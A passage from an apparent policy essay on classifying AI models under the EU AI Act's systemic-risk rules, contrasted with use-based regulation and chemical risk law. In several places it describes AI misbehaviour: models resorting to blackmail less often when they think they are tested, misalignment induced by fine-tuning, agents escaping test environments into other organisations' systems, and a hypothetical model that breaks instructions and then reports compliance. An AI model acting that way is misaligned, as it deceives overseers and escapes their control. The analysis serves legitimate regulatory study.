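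The evidence for an unconditional "yes" is weaker. Rates ranged from 6.5 to 55.1 per cent depending on what the model wrote about its situation, and two testers ranked the same pair of models in opposite orders. A tendency that depends this much on conditions can still be intrinsic, but only if its description includes those conditions. The studies show that stable misaligned goals are possible and worth looking for, but they don't establish that any of these models had one.

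For now, an assessor can defensibly classify a specific version of a model as having a named tendency at a measured rate when given stated tools and instructions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to consider propensities as well as capabilities.

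## Classifying a general-purpose model as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It regulates certain uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and separately regulates the general-purpose models that many products run on. Its strictest duties for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or *systemic-risk models* for short. A model usually joins this class because of how much computation went into its training, and the risk assessment comes afterwards, although the name suggests that it comes first.

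### The definition in Article 3(65)

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give technical criteria for borderline cases.

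Article 3(65) of the Act, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's page *Recital 111*, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Such a risk has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that contain it and the people who use them.

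In this definition, capabilities are the hazard, and reach and spread are the exposure. Foreseeable harm involves both, because predicting harm requires some idea of what the model can do and whom it will affect. Foreseeable harm is an alternative to reach, so a very capable model with few customers can still present a systemic risk.

Article 3(64) describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This is an unusual way to describe a hazard, because it depends on how a model compares with others. The ability to write malware is intrinsic to a model's weights, but the model's rank is extrinsic. If a developer stored a leading model for two years, it could fall well behind newer models even though its weights hadn't changed. Benzene, by contrast, remains just as carcinogenic when chemists discover a stronger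 carcinogen.

### Two routes under Article 51

On the main route, a model is classified as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with appropriate technical tools and methods. Because such tests leave room for argument, Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). The amount of computation is evidence of a hazard, not a hazard in itself. Like the comparison of molecular structures in the Red Book, it is easy to obtain and available before better evidence.

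The other route is a decision by the European Commission, which can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those the main route requires. Annex XIII lists the criteria.

| Annex XIII criterion | Hazard or exposure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network | Hazard, indirectly | Larger models tend to be more capable. |
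| Quality or size of the training data | Hazard, indirectly | More and better data tend to improve a model. |
| Training computation, or its cost, duration or energy use | Hazard, indirectly | It is a rough guide to capability. |
| Types of input and output | Mostly hazard | A model that designs biological sequences may do harm that an image generator can't. |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Both | Test scores describe the model, but its tools depend on the setting. |
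| Impact on the EU market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Exposure | It counts the firms through which outputs reach people. |
| Number of registered end-users | Exposure | It counts people who use the model. |

A model with at least 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact through its reach, which is one of seven criteria. The Commission must still weigh the criteria together and decide whether to classify the model as a systemic risk. The number of business users is also a crude measure of dose, because one user may send the model ten queries a month and another ten million.

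A mediocre model with a very large number of customers is hard to classify. Under recital 111, a model should be considered to present systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact through its reach, and Article 51 likewise lets the Commission consider "capabilities or an impact". But the definition of systemic risk requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. The Commission could cite the recital and Article 51 to support designation, and the provider could cite the definition to oppose it.

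### Estimating the computation

For an ordinary language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A *token* is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

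| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Applies |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Doesn't apply |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

Some models use only part of the network for each token, so the formula should include only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 30 billion per token would need about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below the threshold despite being the largest model in this example.

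The formula also leaves out some computation that counts toward the threshold. Recital 111 includes all computation intended to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of the smaller model's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^24 operations. The smaller model's total rises to 1.03 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, which a provider would miss if it counted only the main training run.

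### Notification and rebuttal under Article 52

A provider whose model meets the threshold has to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Recital 112*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or when it becomes known that it will. Developers have to reserve computers well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold.

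Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train the model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It should notify the AI Office by 15 March, perhaps months before anyone can test the model. According to the recital, early notice is especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because safeguards may be harder to apply after release.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The obvious argument is that training was inefficient and the model is far less capable than the leading models. It would be harder to argue that few people will use the model, since foreseeable harm can be enough even without wide reach. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a systemic risk. After a designation, the provider can ask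 for a reassessment, but it needs new reasons and has to wait at least six months.

In the titanium dioxide case, the authority had to show that it had taken all the relevant factors into account. Under the AI Act, once a model meets the threshold, the Commission doesn't have to make an initial case, and the provider has to make the first argument, against classification. If the Commission rejected a good rebuttal without considering it properly, the provider could presumably still challenge the decision in court.

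### Why the threshold misses goals

The number of operations does not measure what a model tends to do. Two models with 400 billion parameters and the same amount of training data have the same estimated number of operations, even if one regularly deceives its users.

A developer can also create a harmful tendency with very little computation. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples of flawed code to make an aligned model give misaligned answers. If each example had 500 tokens, this training would take about 1.3 × 10^18 operations on the 70-billion-parameter model, a five-millionth of the computation used in the original training. The total would still round to 6.3 × 10^24, so the presumption would not apply.

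Designation wouldn't easily cover a small model with a bad tendency either. Annex XIII doesn't list propensities among its criteria, and the Commission would have to find that the model had capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the leading models. If the model had millions of users, the Commission could rely on its reach, but the designation would then have little to do with the bad tendency.

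The omission is defensible for harms that take skill, because a weak model with a harmful tendency may rarely succeed in causing them. But deleting a customer's records takes hardly any skill, and a small model with the wrong permissions can do it as thoroughly as a large one.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 imposes four duties on providers of models classified as posing systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, which mainly reveals hazards. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which involves both hazard and exposure. It must report serious incidents, which are evidence about both. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. This last duty concerns exposure, because stealing the weights doesn't change them but could let a thief run the model without the developer's limits.

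The details of how to do these things are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, rather than in the article. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code for systemic-risk models, along with a statement from the independent experts who chaired the drafting.

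The process has four main stages, and the provider must complete them before placing the model on the market.

*Identification* starts from a broad list that includes risks to public health and fundamental rights. In every case, the provider must also consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider then writes scenarios of how the harm from each risk could happen.

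In *analysis*, the provider gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can express the estimate as ranges, with probability in percent and damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". Ranges are more useful because others can check them against later events. Monitoring continues after release, and outside evaluators get free access to the strongest version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This gives assessors results both with and without the safeguards. A provider may skip giving this access if its model is as safe as a suitable reference model.

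*Acceptance* means deciding whether the risk is low enough to proceed. Providers define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and add a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. EFSA's margin of 10,000 for DNA-damaging carcinogens is made up of stated factors, but the Code gives no number for its margin. A number would be hard to set because AI has no agreed unit of dose.

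If the risk isn't acceptable, the provider mitigates it. It can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, restrict access to vetted users or withhold the model. Filtering the data may reduce the hazard, whereas vetting users reduces exposure. The provider then repeats the assessment.

The Red Book distinguished the scientific assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do about it. Under the Code, the same company does both. It also chooses the standard for an acceptable risk, which it has to justify to the AI Office in writing.

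One exception in the Code reflects exposure. A provider can skip the Code's security measures if its model is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the weaker model would then add little to what thieves can already get. This reasoning holds for capabilities, but a weaker model might still have a harmful propensity that the public model lacks.

### Misalignment and loss of control in Appendix 1

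Appendix 1 of the Code lists sources of systemic risk under three headings. The capabilities include offensive hacking, self-replication and recognising an evaluation. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent", misalignment with human values, lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes to the model's goals, power-seeking and collusion with other models. The affordances include tools, human oversight and the number of users, but this heading is broader than the ordinary sense of the word. It also covers the vulnerability of the people or surroundings that the model may affect, which disaster researchers would list separately. Another item is how easily an attacker can remove the model's safeguards, which is at least partly a property of the model.

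The Code treats misalignment as a possible source of risk, and loss of control as one of the risks that can result. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Other possible causes include self-replication, deception and the automated improvement of AI systems. A provider has to examine loss of control for every systemic-risk model, even if no test has yet found a misaligned goal.

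Misalignment is hard to test because it depends on what people intended. The Code requires the provider to report how it intends the model to operate, including which principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. An assessor can then compare the model's behaviour with that report.

The Code also covers models that may behave differently when tested. Its definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. Providers must show that their test results fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test, for example by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. This requirement would apply directly to Anthropic's blackmail experiment, where the model resorted to blackmail much less often when it wrote that it was being tested.

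Propensities count for less at the acceptance stage. Providers must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and *may* add propensities. For the four specified risks, including loss of control, they can't replace the tiers with another kind of criterion. A provider could therefore base its loss-of-control tiers entirely on tests of what the model can do. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its main complaints about the model were deception and exceeding the assigned task. Tiers based only on capabilities might not have caught either. Providers still have to consider such findings when they judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but it would be better to require propensities in the loss-of-control tiers.

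### Is the trigger hazard-based?

On a common-sense reading, the Act combines a mostly hazard-based trigger with risk-based duties. Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model sells it to 50 hospitals, and then to 50 million consumers as well. The presumption applies regardless of this increase in exposure, but the increase does affect the duties, because the provider has to take account of the number of users and how it distributes the model.

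The second comparison keeps exposure constant and changes the model. If the 70-billion-parameter version also has 50 million users, the presumption doesn't apply to it. The provider has the Article 55 duties only if other evidence shows high-impact capabilities or the Commission designates the model. Both comparisons support the reading.

Classification takes some account of exposure as well as hazard. The general-purpose rules apply once a provider places a model on the EU market, so some exposure is expected. The Commission can consider a model's reach when designating it, and under recital 111 future thresholds could also take users into account. The duties, meanwhile, aren't purely risk-based, since the Code requires providers to use capability-based tiers and to examine four risks regardless of their first impressions.

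The rival reading is that the trigger was always about risk. *Recital 110*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online copy of the Act, describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. Legislators may have assumed that a leading model on the EU market would soon reach a great many people, and so seen no need to estimate exposure case by case. The presumption would then resemble the EU's generic risk approach to chemicals.

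This is a plausible account of why the rule exists, but it doesn't change how the rule works. Applying the presumption means counting operations, not people. It is therefore fair to call the rule "mostly hazard-based", as long as computation is understood to be a proxy for the hazard.

Classifying a model as a systemic risk mainly obliges its provider to find out how large the risk is and control it. The classification does not ban anything by itself, whereas a substance in category 1A or 1B for cancer is barred from several markets more or less automatically. Wrongly classifying a model burdens its provider with paperwork and testing, so legislators can tolerate a less precise criterion than they could for a ban.

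### Objections to the threshold and the name

The chairs of the Code's Safety and Security chapter worry that the threshold will soon cover too many models. They drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, because they understand the definition as concerning risks at the frontier of capability. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The problem arises because the threshold is fixed while the definition moves with the most advanced models.

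The chairs want the Commission to update the threshold, provide a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider measures other than computation. The Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, but raising it would also let through models that are more hazardous. At 10^26 operations, the 400-billion-parameter model would fall outside the presumption, along with the models that the chairs consider too ordinary for the class.

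The threshold may also cover too few models. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less training, as recital 111 acknowledges. Some models also improve when given more computation while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. The Code tells providers to consider the computing resources used for answering, but only after a model has been classified as a systemic risk.

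The best reply is that training computation is a useful first filter. A provider can calculate it before the model exists, but can test the model's capabilities only afterwards. Computation is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a benchmark. These advantages justify using computation to decide which models need closer examination, though it isn't a good final measure of hazard. Designation can then cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

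That reply holds only if somebody can check the figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. A company can miscount by accident, as the synthetic-data example shows, and one just above the threshold has a reason to undercount deliberately.

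The term "systemic risk" also causes problems because in finance it usually means a failure that spreads from one institution to others, such as a run on one bank that brings down several. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions, but only at the end of a long list that also includes disinformation and discrimination. The Code treats cascading harm as a contributing characteristic, so a risk can be systemic without it. One reply is that the statutory definition matters more than the everyday meaning, and that the Code specifies four risks for providers to address. But those four don't define the whole category, so a provider may still be unsure what else belongs in it.

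The word "risk" is also misleading, because a model can enter the class before anyone has estimated the probability of harm. The old title of IARC's monographs was misleading in the same way. An assessor should take "model with systemic risk" to mean a model that needs a systemic-risk assessment, without assuming how large the risk is.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

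Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require providers to reduce risks and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. In serious cases the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

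Access to the model matters most for judging hazards, because it lets the Commission run its own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. Access can include the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. The Commission can ask the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity, which should make it harder to tune a model to the tests. In urgent cases with preliminary evidence of a breach, it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market.

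The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers. Shortly before the powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

### Requests for information, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, while Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, put the number at about 20. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that the safety questions had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and confirmed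 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms had received requests. Ten is within the range the Code's chairs had assumed, although it may reflect the Commission's priorities more than the number of companies whose models pose a systemic risk.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. So the classification already affects what a provider has to explain to the authorities.

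On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

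Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked a full picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. This lack of awareness is a serious weakness in a system built on self-reporting, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

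The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the scientific panel contributed to the questions. In late November, the panel began planning work on loss of control and other risks. Virkkunen had described requests for information as the first step and said investigations could follow. As far as public reports show, by early December the Commission hadn't fined a provider of a general-purpose model or restricted a model under these rules.

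### Escapes before a model reaches the market

The incidents raise a legal question about the definition at the start of the classification process. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Lawyers cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) say the exclusion for research and development puts testing outside the Act.

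Their argument is strongest for a model that is not yet on the market. The exclusion concerns activities before release, so it is harder to invoke if the provider was already selling the model when a test went wrong. Article 55 also requires providers of models in the systemic-risk class to assess systemic risks from development as well as from sale and use, and the Code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. But a duty that depends on a model being in that class can't easily apply to something that isn't yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

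The exclusion makes sense if a model in a laboratory can't reach anyone outside it. Chemists work with toxic substances under a fume hood on much the same assumption. But an agent that breaks out of its test environment exposes other people before it is released, so the release date is a poor guide to when exposure begins. Legislators could close the gap by applying the incident and security duties from when a provider expects a model to exceed the threshold, which is when it already has to notify the AI Office.

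## Regulating by use, and what each kind of rule catches

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of how customers use the models. The Act also contains use-based rules, which depend on the purpose or setting of the software, whatever model it runs on. They cover a tool that screens job applicants even if it runs on a tiny model, but not a chatbot that recommends films, even if it runs on the largest.

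### From a purpose to a set of duties

Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. To find out whether the Act's high-risk rules apply and what they require, it goes through four steps.

1. The company states the tool's intended purpose. The Act takes this from the company's own instructions, sales material and technical documents.
2. It compares the purpose with Article 6. The article covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, if the product already needs a safety check by an outside body. It also covers the purposes in Annex III, which come under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Ranking applicants comes under employment.
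3. It checks for an exemption. A tool on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow clerical task. The company makes this judgement itself and has to document it. Software that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job is profiling.
4. It carries out the duties. The company must manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its data for bias, keep automatic logs, design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure enough. The employer that buys it has lighter duties, such as assigning a competent person to oversee the tool and telling applicants about it.

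None of these duties apply yet. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission can therefore already enforce the rules for general-purpose models, while an employer can go on using an applicant-ranking tool for another year before the high-risk rules reach it. (The Act's outright bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025.)

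The UK has no such list and relies on its existing regulators. In a 2023 white paper, the government gave them five principles to apply to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It argued against labelling whole sectors as high-risk, because some uses of AI in critical infrastructure, such as detecting superficial scratches on machinery, may pose little risk.

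In the UK, the Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate, with or without software, and a rejected applicant can take a claim to an employment tribunal. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the rules on personal data. If the software company also sold a tool for reading X-rays, it would deal with the medicines regulator. Under this arrangement, Parliament doesn't have to predict uses. But each regulator has powers only over its own field, and none is responsible for regulating a model used in several fields. AISI tests such models but can't order a developer to change one.

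### The case for regulating uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. Three of its four authors work at universities and one works at Microsoft Research. A 2025 version was titled *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*.

They mainly argue that the uses of a general-purpose model have too little in common for one rule to cover well. The same model can rank job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers. People worry about discrimination in hiring, unsuitable content in the stories, invented facts in the legal documents and security flaws in the code. A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky. It is left with technical features such as size and training computation,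 so the rules end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Testing is also easier when the use is known. The developer of a tool that predicts loan defaults can hold back some past loans and check the predictions against what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its customers change its behaviour with prompts and further training. Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of a model in isolation can't adequately reveal concrete harms. This is convincing for accuracy and bias, which depend on the particular applicants or borrowers, but less so for a tendency to exceed authorised limits, since AISI found large differences between models by giving them the same exercise. Still, OpenAI's tests ranked two of those models in the opposite order, which is the kind of instability Wang and colleagues warn about.

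A further argument is that the law rarely holds telephone makers liable for crimes planned by phone, because a general-purpose product has many lawful uses and its maker can't foresee every harmful one. Once a customer has fine-tuned a model, a court may also struggle to tell which company caused which part of the model's behaviour. However, Wang and colleagues don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility. Developers are few, they control what they release, and everyone downstream depends on them.

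The paper's best example of a badly aimed rule is EU law on genetically modified organisms, which targeted crops made with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. These methods also produced crops with commercially useful traits, but the rule didn't cover them. Wang and colleagues say these crops may be as risky as the regulated ones, or more so. They expect a threshold for training computation to fail in a similar way, since it could cover a harmless climate model and leave out a misinformation bot that takes little computation to train.

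The crop example is an argument against rules based on how a product is made. A rule about the crop's own properties, such as whether it produces a toxin, would have covered both methods. Wang and colleagues are wary of benchmark scores too, but a computation threshold is much less directly connected to the harm than a measured tendency to break instructions.

They accept technical rules for models as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules about uses and consequences must be demonstrably impractical for the risk, the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the technical rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. Nuclear safety is one of their examples, because punishing the operator cannot undo a meltdown. They think the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon may justify similar treatment, and they also mention loss of control over advanced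 AI. So they support use-based rules for most harms but leave room for much of what the EU's Code of Practice sets out for systemic-risk models.

### Ebers's objection, and two separate questions

The AI Act calls its approach risk-based. The legal scholar Martin Ebers agrees that legislators should regulate risks from applications, but he objects that a fixed list of uses isn't truly risk-based. Annex III lists typical cases in advance, and it applies to a particular tool without anyone having to estimate that tool's risk. According to Ebers, the EU never explained how it chose the entries, had little empirical evidence for them, and settled much of the list by political compromise.

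Ebers expects the Act to classify some low-risk systems as high-risk and to miss some dangerous ones. A program that finds duplicate records or tidies up someone's prose can be listed just because of the sector it serves. Its provider can claim the exemption but must then document why it applies. Health software that doesn't count as a medical device may stay outside the high-risk rules even if it endangers patients. The Act's full risk-management duties apply only after a system is classified as high-risk, so they mostly concern how to reduce a risk that legislators have already presumed. Ebers also complains that the Act doesn't weigh benefits against risks, as EU law on medical devices does. He wants the Commission to use its power to amend the list, with better evidence and a published method.

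Ebers is right about how the list works. The ranking tool is high-risk whether an employer has ten applicants or 100,000. Legislators did consider exposure in general terms, and Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how widely a type of system is used before adding it to the list. That makes Annex III similar to the EU's generic risk approach to chemicals, except that it presumes the hazard as well as the exposure, so a ranking tool is on the list even if its model has no bad tendencies.

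But Ebers includes two requirements in "truly risk-based": the law should regulate applications, and it should assess the risk in the case at hand. A law can meet one requirement without the other. It is clearer to ask first whether a rule regulates applications, and then whether exposure helps determine if the rule applies. Both chemical law and AI law have examples of all four combinations. Several of the chemical examples come from the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals.

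| | Exposure doesn't count case by case | Exposure counts |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule attaches to the whole substance or model** | TSCA's special rules for certain persistent, toxic chemicals; the AI Act's presumption for models above 10^25 operations | EPA's 2024 procedures, with one finding per chemical; the Commission's power to designate a model partly because of its reach |
| **The rule attaches to a use** | The EU's ban on carcinogens in cosmetics; the AI Act's Annex III list | EPA's 2017 procedures, with one finding per use; the UK's reliance on sector regulators |

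The boundaries between these kinds of rule aren't always clear. The cosmetics ban has exceptions, and TSCA's special rules in section 6(h) apply only if some exposure is likely, though the amount of exposure then matters much less. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* describes a 2026 case about the flame retardant decaBDE. EPA had argued that levels in treated sewage sludge were too low to justify regulation. The judges held that under section 6(h), low exposure can't justify declining to regulate at all.

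### One finding for a chemical, or one for each use

For most chemicals, TSCA requires a full risk evaluation. Congress amended the law in 2016 to make EPA decide whether chemicals already on the market present an "unreasonable risk" under their conditions of use. Those conditions include how people make, process, use and dispose of a chemical, so EPA has to weigh exposure. Since then, EPA has changed its position more than once on whether to make one finding for the whole chemical or a separate finding for each use.

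EPA has judged the risk of the solvent methylene chloride both use by use and as a whole. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* reports that EPA's 2017 procedures required a separate finding for each use. In 2020 EPA examined 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them. In 2022, under the next administration, it replaced those findings with a single finding for the chemical. A 2024 rule based on that finding phased out all but 13 uses and set strict exposure limits for those that remained. EPA could therefore judge the chemical as a whole and still distinguish between uses when it chose the restrictions.

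EPA made the whole-chemical approach its general rule in *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). The industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2024) explains that, under this rule, EPA makes a single risk determination for a substance and identifies the uses that "significantly contribute" to it. The agency may not leave out any use or route of exposure.

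Nancy Beck, a toxicologist and former senior EPA official then at a law firm, had attacked the idea in a 2021 column for Chemical Watch. She wrote that it "sounds a lot like a hazard based approach", since a chemical's hazard stays the same while its risk varies by use. Her argument conflates the two questions. EPA had said it would keep analysing every use, and two equally toxic chemicals could still get different findings if people inhaled much less of one.

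Beck raised a better objection when she asked whether a safe use might no longer be recognized as safe because other uses of the same chemical are dangerous. For methylene chloride, that would affect the 6 uses out of 53 that EPA had found to pose no unreasonable risk.

There is also a case for judging the chemical as a whole, because hazard quotients add up across uses as they do across pollutants. If someone is exposed to the same solvent at work and in a hobby at home, an assessor who looks at each use alone could approve both, even though the combined exposure exceeds the reference level. In a dispute over another solvent, trichloroethylene, several states defend EPA's rule in a court brief as properly targeting the risk of the substance "as a whole" (California Attorney General, 2026).

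EPA made the dispute harder to follow by changing its exposure estimates at the same time. Its earlier findings had assumed that workers wear adequate protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, and in 2022 it dropped that assumption. Whether to assume workers are protected is a separate question from whether EPA should make one finding or 53.

In September 2025, after another change of administration, EPA proposed to return to a separate finding for each use. Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026), in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, count this as the third version of the procedures since 2016. They report that the proposal would also let EPA leave out uses and exposures unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. EPA planned to publish the final rule in April 2026 but missed that date.

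On 15 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* calls it the first appellate ruling on a risk-management rule under the 2016 amendments to TSCA. The court held that TSCA clearly requires EPA to assess the risk of each use, and that EPA couldn't ignore evidence that workers wear protective equipment. It annulled both the methylene chloride rule and the finding behind it, and sent them back to EPA (Bergeson 2026, *The East Fork Decision*).

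EPA submitted its final procedures for White House review on 4 November. Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 23 November. The 2024 procedures were therefore still in place then, although they conflicted with the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind other appeals courts, where challenges to the rules for trichloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride are pending. Even within the Fifth Circuit, a panel that dismissed an asbestos case on 19 November declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for other TSCA rules, according to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*.

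EPA weighed exposure under both the 2017 and 2024 procedures and would continue to do so under the 2025 proposal. Legislators who decide that exposure should count for AI models would therefore still have to choose between one finding per model and one per use. A single finding might burden thousands of harmless uses because of a few dangerous ones. Separate findings would be fairer, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model the way EPA listed 53 uses of methylene chloride.

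### One model in four situations

We can compare the rules using the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model from the calculation of training operations. Its training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the EU presumes it is a systemic-risk model. Suppose it also has a harmful propensity. In 1 run out of 1,000, it breaks an instruction that would prevent it from finishing its task, then reports that it complied.

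| Situation | The EU's model-level rules | Use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use before release | The developer has to notify the AI Office; its other duties are open to dispute | Usually don't apply |
| Recruitment tool | The developer assesses systemic risks, but not a particular employer's rankings | Full high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Office agent with internet access | The developer has to consider what the model might do with tools | Usually don't apply before any harm |
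| Published weights | Strong duties before release, little control afterwards | Apply to companies that put a copy to a listed use |

**Internal use.** The developer's engineers use the model to write software before anyone outside the company can buy it. At 5,000 runs a day, the model breaks about five instructions daily, and some of those may limit which computers it can reach. Writing software isn't an Annex III use, but using the model to assess the engineers' performance would be, because Annex III covers monitoring and evaluating workers.

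The model-level rules look stricter, but a developer might still avoid them for a model it uses only internally. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but says that systemic-risk models should always have to comply. The developer could still claim that it is only testing the model and rely on the Act's exclusion for research and development. If its engineers use the model to write the company's everyday software, though, that arguably goes beyond testing.

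**The recruitment tool.** A software company builds the model into a tool that ranks applicants and instructs it to ignore their age and address. If 20,000 people apply and each application takes one run, the tool breaks an instruction in about 20 cases and reports that it complied. The high-risk rules suit this problem well. The company has to test the tool for this use and keep logs. An inspector can compare the logs with the tool's reports to find violations that a manager reading only the reports would miss.

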